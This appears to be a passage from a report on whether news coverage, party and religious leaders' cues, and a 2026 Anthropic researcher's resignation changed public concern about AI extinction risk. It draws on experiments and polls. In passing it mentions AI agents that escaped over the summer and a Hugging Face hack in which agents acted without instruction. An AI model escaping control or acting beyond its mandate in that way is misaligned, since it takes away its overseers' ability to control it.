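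One group saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another saw five about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. The table shows how much the headlines about the threat to humanity changed the average ratings.

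| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
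| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Researchers who test dozens of hypotheses will find some effects by chance. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, only three of the changes were clearly different from zero: the two increases in ratings of existential harm on the five-point scale, and the February increase in ratings of immediate harm.

Headlines about extinction make people take it more seriously, but only slightly. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 readers in 100 moving up one point on the five-point scale while the others stay where they were. The capability question also mixed two beliefs by having readers rate how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. A reader who thinks AI could kill everyone but almost certainly won't might give extinction a high rating. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem, and from May onwards they asked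 about likelihood and impact separately.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Like AlgorithmWatch, the editors of *Nature* have argued that extinction warnings distract people from present harm. Their editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and answers it.

Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this among individual readers. The only supporting result was the 0.42-point drop in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June estimates are precise enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale improbable, for either perceived likelihood or impact. People who had just read about extinction still considered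 it less likely than immediate harms.

But one risk can crowd out another only if they compete for something scarce. Survey respondents can give every risk a high rating, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and senators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments, which do not show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

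The argument about institutions also has weak points. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from current harm. But the release of ChatGPT could explain the investment and the fear of extinction equally well, without either causing the other. The count by Allaham and colleagues also suggests that extinction had taken little news space from other harms by late 2024.

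Messages about extinction tend to do worse than messages about other AI risks when people have to choose between them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, whose survey of public concerns also put extinction last. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still worry people. The public may also have become more receptive to talk of extinction since the summer of 2026.

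### Articles, talks and films

Full articles and videos seem to have larger effects than headlines, but the evidence is weaker. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* tested seven real news items about extinction risk in April 2023, each on 50 Americans from Prolific. Participants listed likely causes of human extinction before and after reading or watching the item. AI entered or moved up the list for 52% of those who read an article from The Economist and about 30% of those who saw items from Fox News. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

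There was no control group, and participants who were asked about extinction, shown an article about AI and asked again could guess what the researchers hoped to find. That probably explains part of the gap between these results and Hoes and Gilardi's. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist and fewer trusted Fox News. But the items also differed in content, and the Fox News items might be more persuasive to Fox News's own audience. A reader commenting on a summary of Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier study by the same group, noted that 74% of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

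Stories about a single victim worry people more than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots. Every story raised concern, but stories about one person raised it more than those that gave the scale of the problem, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This makes it easier to raise concern about existing harms than about extinction, which has no victims yet. Trippenbach and colleagues report that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction risk and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

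People at Nate Soares's Harvard event in March 2026 heard much more of the argument. He spoke for 13 minutes, followed by a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares report that the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority started at 93%, so it had little room to rise, and reached 96%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about half of the 180 people present did not complete both surveys, and there was no control group.

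People who already know the subject seem less likely to change their views. The few self-described experts at Harvard did not raise their estimates. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read articles on AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to be conclusive.

Many people get their ideas about AI from films and television. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator*. There appears to be no published experiment on the most relevant recent film, the documentary *The AI Doc*, which *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (Tallerico, 2026) listed for release on March 27, 2026.

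The effects of sponsored videos and influencers' posts about AI risk are also untested. Incerti and colleagues' experiment on pro-China TikTok videos would be a good model. They made some participants watch the videos and gave others a mixed feed in which they could skip anything. The mixed feed is closer to real life, where a persuasive video has no effect on someone who scrolls past it.

None of these studies of AI messages measured how long the effects lasted. All of them measured people's opinions within minutes or hours of the message.

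### Why coverage and concern rise together

Outside an experiment, a rise in worry that follows a rise in coverage has at least three possible explanations. The coverage may have worried people. People may already have been worried, and editors may have published more stories to meet their interest. Or an event may have caused both. When ChatGPT came out, millions of people tried it and journalists wrote about it, so concern would probably have risen along with coverage even if nobody had read the articles.

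When news coverage rises before public worry does, the coverage may not have caused the worry. A newspaper can report an event the same day, while a pollster may take weeks to ask about it, so coverage will usually seem to come first even if people were reacting to the event itself.

Comparing people who follow different news sources has a similar weakness, because people choose their sources, but it can still be informative when the differences are small. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that media habits and political ideology predicted people's views of climate science much better than their views of AI science. Conservative and liberal media had given their audiences different accounts of climate change for decades, but had not yet done so for AI. The gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction risk has since widened, perhaps partly because of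 cues from party leaders.

### Effects on salience and on belief

Concern about AI stayed close to 50% in Pew's surveys after 2023, when it should have kept rising if more coverage steadily made people more worried. Coverage may have had its full effect early on, or reassuring stories may have offset the alarming ones. Either way, the amount of news about AI is a poor predictor of how concerned people say they are.

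It may be a better predictor of whether AI comes to mind at all. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI in the question. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share who named AI, robots or computers:

| Date | Share who named AI |
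|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| After the summer of 2026 | 34% |

The surveys had about 300 participants each, again from Prolific, so the title's reference to "the US public" is too broad. Even so, chance would not easily explain the last increase. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share who named AI unprompted doubled. Over almost the same period, the share who told YouGov, when asked directly, that they were concerned about AI ending the human race went from 46% to 45%.

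AI came to mind more readily as a possible cause of extinction, while concern about it stayed the same when pollsters asked, which is what we would expect from agenda-setting. It is hard to conclude more than this. The Observatory attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and the agents that escaped over the summer, "paired with much media attention", and the survey cannot separate the effects of these factors.

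Almost all the evidence that coverage changes belief comes from the experiments, which show small effects right after reading. National polls have stayed flat, which suggests that these effects fade, that opposing messages cancel them out, or that few people read enough about extinction for it to matter.

### How to separate news from events

Surveys that are already running when something unexpected happens can help show whether news coverage changes how worried people are. Suppose a pollster interviews part of a large panel each day, in random order, and an AI company unexpectedly announces that its agents have escaped. The people interviewed in the three days before the announcement will be much like those interviewed in the three days after, so any sizeable difference in how worried they are is probably due to the announcement and the coverage of it. Annenberg's summer survey ended two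 days before OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face incident, so it can't be used for this comparison.

That comparison would measure the combined effect of the event and its coverage. To isolate the effect of the coverage, researchers need some people to see more of it for reasons unrelated to their interest in AI. They could compare incidents that made headlines on quiet news days with similar ones that got less coverage because of an election or a hurricane, but they would need many incidents.

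They could also create the difference themselves by inviting a random half of the panel to follow a newsletter about AI. Suppose 60% of the invited half read it, 20% of the others find it on their own, and a month later the share who are very concerned is 3 points higher in the invited half. The invitation led an extra 40% of the invited half to read the newsletter, so reading it raised the share who are very concerned among those people by 3 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5 points. This works only if the invitation affected people's concern solely by getting them to read the newsletter.

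Panel members should answer separate questions about how important an issue AI is and how dangerous they think it is, then answer both again after one month and six months. If AI rose in their ranking of important issues and fell again within weeks, as the issue-attention cycle predicts, while their estimates of the danger stayed the same, then news had affected their attention but not their beliefs. If their estimates of the danger rose and were still higher after six months, when coverage had faded, their beliefs would have changed.

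## Whether people take their view of AI risk from leaders

Few people have time to study how AI systems behave, so many may rely on elite cues. If they do, public concern could rise or fall with what leaders say, even when nothing about AI has changed. Political scientists have studied this kind of influence for decades, mostly on subjects such as war, taxes and the climate.

### How a leader's message changes opinion

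John Zaller, a political scientist at UCLA, set out the best-known model, which he called receive-accept-sample, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People receive a message when they come across it and understand it, which happens more often to those who follow politics closely. They accept it unless they can see that it conflicts with their loyalties or values. When a pollster later asks for their opinion, they average whatever considerations come to mind, as MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the book explain.

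*John Zaller's RAS Model*, a university handout, says that at the second step people resist a message only if they know enough to notice that it conflicts with their political leanings. Democrats have less reason to reject an argument for faster AI development if they do not know it comes from the White House.

The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is therefore the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. Suppose President Trump argues that slowing AI down would hand the lead to China. The numbers in this example are invented:

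| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Democrats: chance of accepting | Democrats who change | Republicans: chance of accepting | Republicans who change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 90% | 9% | 90% | 9% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 90% | 45% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% | 90% | 81% |

Democrats who pay little attention would usually accept the argument but rarely hear it. Those who pay close attention nearly always hear it, but they recognise it as Trump's and reject it. Democrats in between hear it fairly often and don't always recognise it as Trump's, so their views change most. If the chance of hearing the argument is *a* and the chance of accepting it is 1 − *a*, the chance of a change is *a*(1 − *a*), which peaks at 25% when *a* is one half. Republicans have no reason to resist the argument, so their views change more the more attention they pay.

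Zaller's *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991) extends the model to two opposing streams of messages. When each party's leaders argue their own side, attentive supporters hear both sides but accept only their own party's arguments, so the most attentive supporters of each party end up furthest apart. Zaller's *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) shows this pattern in a 2008 survey of registered voters. Among well-informed people who wanted to stay in Iraq, 89% did not support government action on global warming, compared with 37% of those who wanted to pull out. A view on the war does not imply a view on the climate, so many of these people had probably taken both from their party. Zaller cautions that they might also have reached the two views separately, from shared values.

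By 2012, Zaller thought his book had overstated how much leaders influence public opinion. Politicians often guess what voters will want and say that, so a cue can reflect public opinion as well as shape it. He also cites research by Gabriel Lenz, who found that presidents can persuade their party's supporters to adopt a position, but that the supporters give it little weight when they vote.

### The parallel with climate change

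On climate change, as on AI, most people depend on others for what they know. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party increasingly predicted environmental concern, especially about global warming. But people seemed to sort themselves by party only once they had learned about the subject and knew where leaders stood, as Zaller's model predicts.

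*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) examined why overall American concern about climate change rose and fell between 2002 and 2010. Elite cues and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also had an effect, but its volume depended largely on the same two factors. Extreme weather had no effect, and publicising scientific information had very little.

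Two of the three researchers later extended the analysis to 2013, combining 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern. They measured cues partly by coding whether climate press releases in a congressional database supported or opposed climate science and action. Elite cues and campaigning by advocacy groups again affected concern, but this time so did the weather. The change is a reason for caution, and the researchers warned that they had too few quarters for so many possible causes. If the finding about coverage also holds for AI, some of the effect people attribute to journalists may come from the politicians they quote.

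People can also move away from the views of leaders they dislike. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared party cues in American climate coverage with public opinion over time. They concluded that messages from Democratic politicians had helped to turn Republicans against climate science, which suggests that the other side's leaders can influence people as much as their own.

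The parallel with AI may fail for several reasons. Climate scientists largely agree that people are warming the planet, whereas AI experts disagree about extinction, so a voter can find a distinguished expert who holds almost any view. Americans also had decades to learn the parties' positions on climate. *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on case studies and a survey of legislators, describes broad bipartisan support in the early years of AI policy, when legislators had no established party cues to follow. Finally, many people use AI or live near a proposed data centre, so they have more than leaders' statements on which to base their views.

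### What leaders said about AI

President Trump has taken the clearest position, rejecting warnings of doom and opposing a slowdown because he thinks it would help China. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Vice President JD Vance had made a similar argument in February 2025, when he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

Not all other Republicans have followed. Toscano and Stone (2026) recount in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* how the party's leaders in Congress twice failed to pass a measure stopping states from regulating AI, after which Trump issued an executive order asking officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Senator Ted Cruz was as alarmed about extinction as Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats. Governors of both parties moved towards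 restrictions on data centres over the summer. One consultant told Axios that if Greg Abbott of Texas and Kathy Hochul of New York could agree on something, it was probably not a Chinese operation.

Company heads also disagreed. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for "pacing" the development of the most advanced AI, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed broad slowdowns. Outside American politics, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, published in May 2026, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Later that year, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

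Americans looking for a cue on AI could therefore find leaders on either side, often within their own party. Only Republicans had a consistent signal from their party's leader, Trump, who opposed slowing AI development.

### Experiments on messages and messengers

The largest relevant experiment tested political messages without party labels. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and the economy, attributed to a fictitious politician.

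In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements brought the two sides closer together, because initial optimists responded more to the pessimistic statement and initial pessimists responded more to the optimistic one. This lack of resistance fits Zaller's condition, since readers had no sign that the speaker belonged to the other party. However, the statements did little to move people to act. The optimistic and balanced ones made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Of all participants, 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did.

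In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans a positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet, and compared them with a control group. Participants rated that effect from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered ratings by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a news outlet. Across all the study's questions, the messenger clearly affected answers to only one, about a preference for AI-enabled fridges.

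This is good evidence that content can matter more than the speaker, but it is a weak test of elite cues. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority, and neither messenger was tied to a political party. Telling people that experts agree is another kind of expert cue. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which such messages increased support for AI research indirectly, by persuading people that scientists agreed. A similar message about extinction risk would be dishonest, because AI researchers' estimates of that risk differ enormously.

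The closest thing to a test of whether Trump's name affects support is a Politico poll of 2,093 adults in January 2026. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 49% supported a plan to build more data centres in the United States, but 28% did when the question described a push by Trump to develop AI by building them (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers*). Support among voters undecided about the midterms fell from 36% to 15%.

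This looks like the kind of backlash that Merkley and Stecula described. But the second question also added AI, which many people dislike for other reasons. Barry Rabe of the University of Michigan thought that both Trump and AI had negative associations, but that the large drop among Democrats and undecided voters suggested Trump was the main cause. A better test would be to ask a random half of respondents about the same AI plan without his name.

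Even a well-controlled experiment might exaggerate how much cues affect people in daily life. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party cues in real news stories barely changed people's views on policy, although earlier experiments with artificial texts often found strong effects. Besides a politician's position, real stories usually contain arguments and facts that readers can respond to instead. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attaches party leaders' names to views on extinction risk.

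### Whether opinion divides as leaders do

If Americans follow their party's leaders, the parties' supporters should have drifted apart as Trump took a firm side. They did. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share in each party, including independents who lean towards it, who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
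|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 37% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 52% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | 52% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern about AI rose 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. The release of ChatGPT could explain two almost identical rises more easily than cues from party leaders who disagreed. From 2023 to 2026, concern fell 10 points among Republicans and rose 10 among Democrats, so the national figure was the same at the end of the period as at the start. Party cues may therefore explain which Americans are worried about AI, but almost nothing about how many are.

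The people whose views changed also fit the model. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. People with strong political views usually follow politics more closely, so they were the most likely to receive the cues and to know which ones to reject.

Other explanations also fit this pattern. People may trust a new technology more when their own party is in charge of regulating it, whatever its leaders say about AI. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked* (2026) reports that 57% of MAGA supporters were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, compared with 36% of all voters. Democrats may also have turned against AI because they disliked the businessmen who had grown close to Trump. In Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1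 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. Anthropic had publicly angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards on its AI, yet its scores in the two parties differed by only 1 point. If Republicans simply took their view of AI companies from the White House, Anthropic should have been much less popular with them.

Work could also explain part of the gap. In a survey of employees, *The Politics of AI* (2026) found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work, a difference due largely to education and occupation. Democrats more often work in occupations that AI could affect, which may help explain why the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share barely changed. But regular users tend to be less negative about AI, so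 Democrats' greater use of it does not easily explain why their general concern grew.

#### Where voters ignore their leaders

On several questions, most Republicans disagree with President Trump. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, in which 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly. The 22-point gap is consistent with some influence from Trump, but he had not persuaded most of his party.

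Most Republicans also wanted more oversight than Trump had offered. His executive order of June 2 relied on AI developers' voluntary cooperation. Weeks later, the AI Policy Institute found that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats favoured a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI*.

Many Republicans may not know Trump's position on AI or, in Zaller's terms, may not have received the message. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on September 15 and 16, found that 77% of Republicans approved of him as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 42% were not sure. Asked what he prioritized in AI policy, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% did not know. Guber's results suggest that the parties could move further apart on AI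 as more people learn where their leaders stand.

Neither party is widely trusted on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults thought Democrats would handle AI better, 21% chose Republicans and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll from the same month in which Republicans had a small lead. People who trust neither party on AI have less reason to believe what either party's leaders say about how dangerous it is.

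Religious leaders may have more influence than politicians or technology leaders. In January 2026, Toscano and Stone found that 60% of voters agreed with a statement by Pope Leo and 44% with one by the Republican senator Josh Hawley. Voters agreed least with statements by Altman, the White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen. But the statements made different claims, so the results may reflect what voters already believed more than whom they trust.

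### Whether leaders spoke first

The timing of the party split only partly fits Trump's influence. Republican concern fell by 4 points in 2024, before he returned to office, and by another 5 the next year. Democratic concern did not rise until 2025. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found in December 2025 that the share of liberals who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 13 points in two years. The Pope's encyclical and Amodei's essay can't explain that increase, because both appeared in 2026. A reaction against Trump might explain it, since he had supported rapid development throughout 2025.

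Yearly polls can't show whether opinion changed after a particular speech, and none of the polls described here measured Republicans' views just before and just after Trump called AI warnings a "hoax".

Data centres provide better evidence on who led whom. In Politico's January poll, 55% of Trump voters who called themselves MAGA Republicans supported a data centre in their local area, compared with 38% of his other voters and 36% of Harris voters, according to Viral Trends Report (2026), a blog that reposted Politico's article. Trump's keenest supporters were therefore the most favourable, as the theory predicts. But Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that by July, opposition to a data centre within three miles of home had risen from 26% to 33% among Trump voters and from 33% to 53% among Harris voters. Trump's support for the industry may have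 slowed the rise in opposition among his voters, but did not prevent it.

The governors seem to have followed the public, since opinion had turned against data centres months before they changed course. Politicians who expect to face angry voters have a reason to shift first, or at least not last, which is what Zaller meant when he said that cues partly reflect opinion. The governors' shift may still have made opposition more respectable. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*, a memo from an advocacy group, reports that voters trusted their governor to protect them from data centres in 66% of randomised match-ups, compared with 44% for the Trump administration.

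Some members of Congress learned about extinction risk directly from people who warn about it. Mowshowitz writes that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, became worried after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Others started asking about it only after the public alarm of September 2026. Soares had once struggled to get lawmakers' attention, but when he went to Washington that month to meet one representative, about six came through the room with questions, including "How much time do we have?"

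## Why one resignation spread when earlier warnings did not

The lawmakers who questioned Soares in September were reacting partly to posts by a researcher few of them could have heard of. On the evening of September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage when an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. In a seven-post thread, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he added that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press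 but express fear in private.

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon told Axios he was worried about where the industry was heading but had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. He did not reveal an accident or a cover-up. His most striking claim was about what his colleagues believed, so they were best placed to confirm or deny it.

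### How colleagues and politicians responded

Several colleagues confirmed Coxon's account. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent AI. Joe Benton, an Anthropic safety researcher, called the account "broadly accurate". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that scientists at OpenAI also backed the warning, while a Pentagon official dismissed it as a doom loop. Within days, Dario Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that Amodei still planned to keep building.

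These replies are good evidence that some senior people at Anthropic shared Coxon's fear, but not that everyone who builds AI does. The median respondent in AI Impacts' latest survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the question had no deadline, whereas Coxon wrote about the next few years.

Politicians such as Ted Cruz responded within about two days, and Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing. Lichtenberg reports that in Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Outside politics, the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, according to Fortune (2026).

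Others in the industry followed him, including Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. His team there was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Mowshowitz calls this a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they had kept private once they see others do so. A cascade can make a belief seem to be spreading when people are only becoming more open about it.

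### Three resignations compared

Coxon's post reached a far larger audience than two earlier resignation posts by AI safety researchers.

| Researcher | Date | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
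| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Over 100 million within two days |

X produces these view counts, and outsiders cannot audit them. It counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, even if the same person has already seen it. So 100 million views means fewer than 100 million people, many of whom will have scrolled past. But the counting method cannot plausibly explain why Coxon's post got about 100 times as many views as Sharma's, because both appeared in the same year and their views were counted over similar periods.

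Seniority does not explain the difference either. Leike had led OpenAI's work on alignment, while Coxon had been at Anthropic for about four months. Geoffrey Hinton was more eminent than either when he left Google in 2023. Lichtenberg suggests that Hinton had no public backlash to build on, because AI was then "mostly a story of astonishment". Pew's surveys count against part of this explanation, since general concern about AI rose most around the time of Hinton's departure.

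Sharma resigned in February 2026, just as opposition to data centres began to rise. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that 77% of respondents were worried about higher electricity rates, and Data Center Watch had counted at least 75 projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. People who were already angry with AI companies may have been more willing to share an insider's attack on them. If so, the post should have spread fastest in areas with disputes over data centres. X could check this with its own data.

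The other big change was the Hugging Face hack, which gave readers something neither Leike nor Sharma could offer, a real example of AI agents doing something nobody had told them to do. The hack also influenced Coxon, who pointed to it when the comedian Jon Stewart asked him when he first saw the danger, according to RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026). Quinnipiac's polls found hardly any change over those months in the share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good, although Fortune credits the hack with pushing anxiety about AI to "all-time highs".

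The wording may have mattered too. Coxon named an outcome, a deadline and the people who feared it. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but in the sentence he quotes, Leike complains about a company's priorities. Coxon had also given the Wall Street Journal an interview in advance, and senior colleagues backed him in public.

Any of these differences could have been decisive, and three resignations are too few to show which mattered. Luck may also have played a large part. One post can get enough early attention to spread when a similar one does not, because of when an algorithm shows it or who happens to share it first.

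### What happened to salience

The best evidence that the alarm reached ordinary voters comes from the pollster David Shor. In January 2026, his firm surveyed 8,559 people and ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance, though AI had already risen more than any other issue over the previous year (Blue Rose Research, 2026). AI had climbed to 22nd by the time Shor posted in September that it had risen as much in one week as in the previous year (quoted in Mowshowitz).

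The rise Shor describes could have been fast but small. To use invented percentages, if 4% of voters considered AI a top issue a year before the resignation and 6% did just before it, an increase to 8% in a week would fit his description. The posts as quoted give neither the size of the increase nor the number of people surveyed, and Mowshowitz does not give their exact date. The week probably also included some of the statements by Hubinger, Amodei and the senators, so Shor's figure measures the effect of the whole episode, not just the effect of Coxon's post.

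Shor also found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected it to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years. Without earlier answers to the same questions, these figures cannot show whether the resignation changed anyone's beliefs. Many voters already held such views in October 2025, when AI was much less prominent.

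### The dispute over coordination

Critics soon argued that the resignation was a publicity campaign. The Daily Wire called it "an op", "no question about it", but also wrote that the concerns deserved to be taken seriously. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, described it as the start of a well-funded operation to win support for Democrats who wanted to regulate AI.

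Some of their evidence is solid, including the interview Coxon had arranged with the Wall Street Journal. Townhall (2026) reports that three prominent AI safety advocates reposted him within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The 14th person to repost him worked for Coefficient Giving, which Dustin Moskovitz funds. In 2022, Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation backed by Moskovitz.

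Coxon's account had almost no followers, so the first people who shared his post probably heard about it from someone, unless they looked him up after reading the newspaper. But a scholarship four years earlier is weak evidence that anyone planned his resignation, because donors tend to fund people who already share their outlook.

Other claims were wrong or doubtful. One commentator used a photograph from a July conference to argue that Coxon had spent less than two months at Anthropic. Coxon said he had spent four months there, and RedState, a conservative site otherwise highly critical of him, also reported four.

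#### The communications firm

The most serious allegation came on September 24, when Pirate Wires, a publication that covers technology and politics, reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been booking Coxon's interviews. The firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Nate Soares is president. Asianet Newsable reports that the firm's clients have also included Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher.

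Pirate Wires had an email in which DEY. tried to book Coxon for an interview, and two people with direct knowledge told the publication that the firm was working with him. RedState dates the email to September 9, the day after the resignation. One source also said that DEY. had booked Soares in advance for interviews that would coincide with the announcement. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a repost of the publication's own summary, also attributes this claim to a single source.

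On September 9, the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he answered, "Not at all." His denial to the Washington Post was narrower. *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (Althouse, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report that he "didn’t work with any organizations to promote his announcement before posting it on X". He acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, but said he did this after posting it.

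The narrower denial is consistent with the email, because a person who suddenly becomes famous may well accept help with interviews the next day. Coxon's answer to Baier is harder to defend if DEY. was already working for him at the time. He may have thought Baier was asking whether someone had put him up to resigning, but neither he nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires' requests for comment, and neither is known to have replied since.

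The claim about Soares matters more than the email because, if true, it would mean that the firm knew about the resignation in advance. A dated booking request or an invoice could settle it, but would show only that someone had planned the publicity. People can sincerely believe a warning and still hire professionals to spread it, and Pirate Wires did not show that Coxon's warning was false or that anyone had written it for him.

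#### How much coordination could achieve

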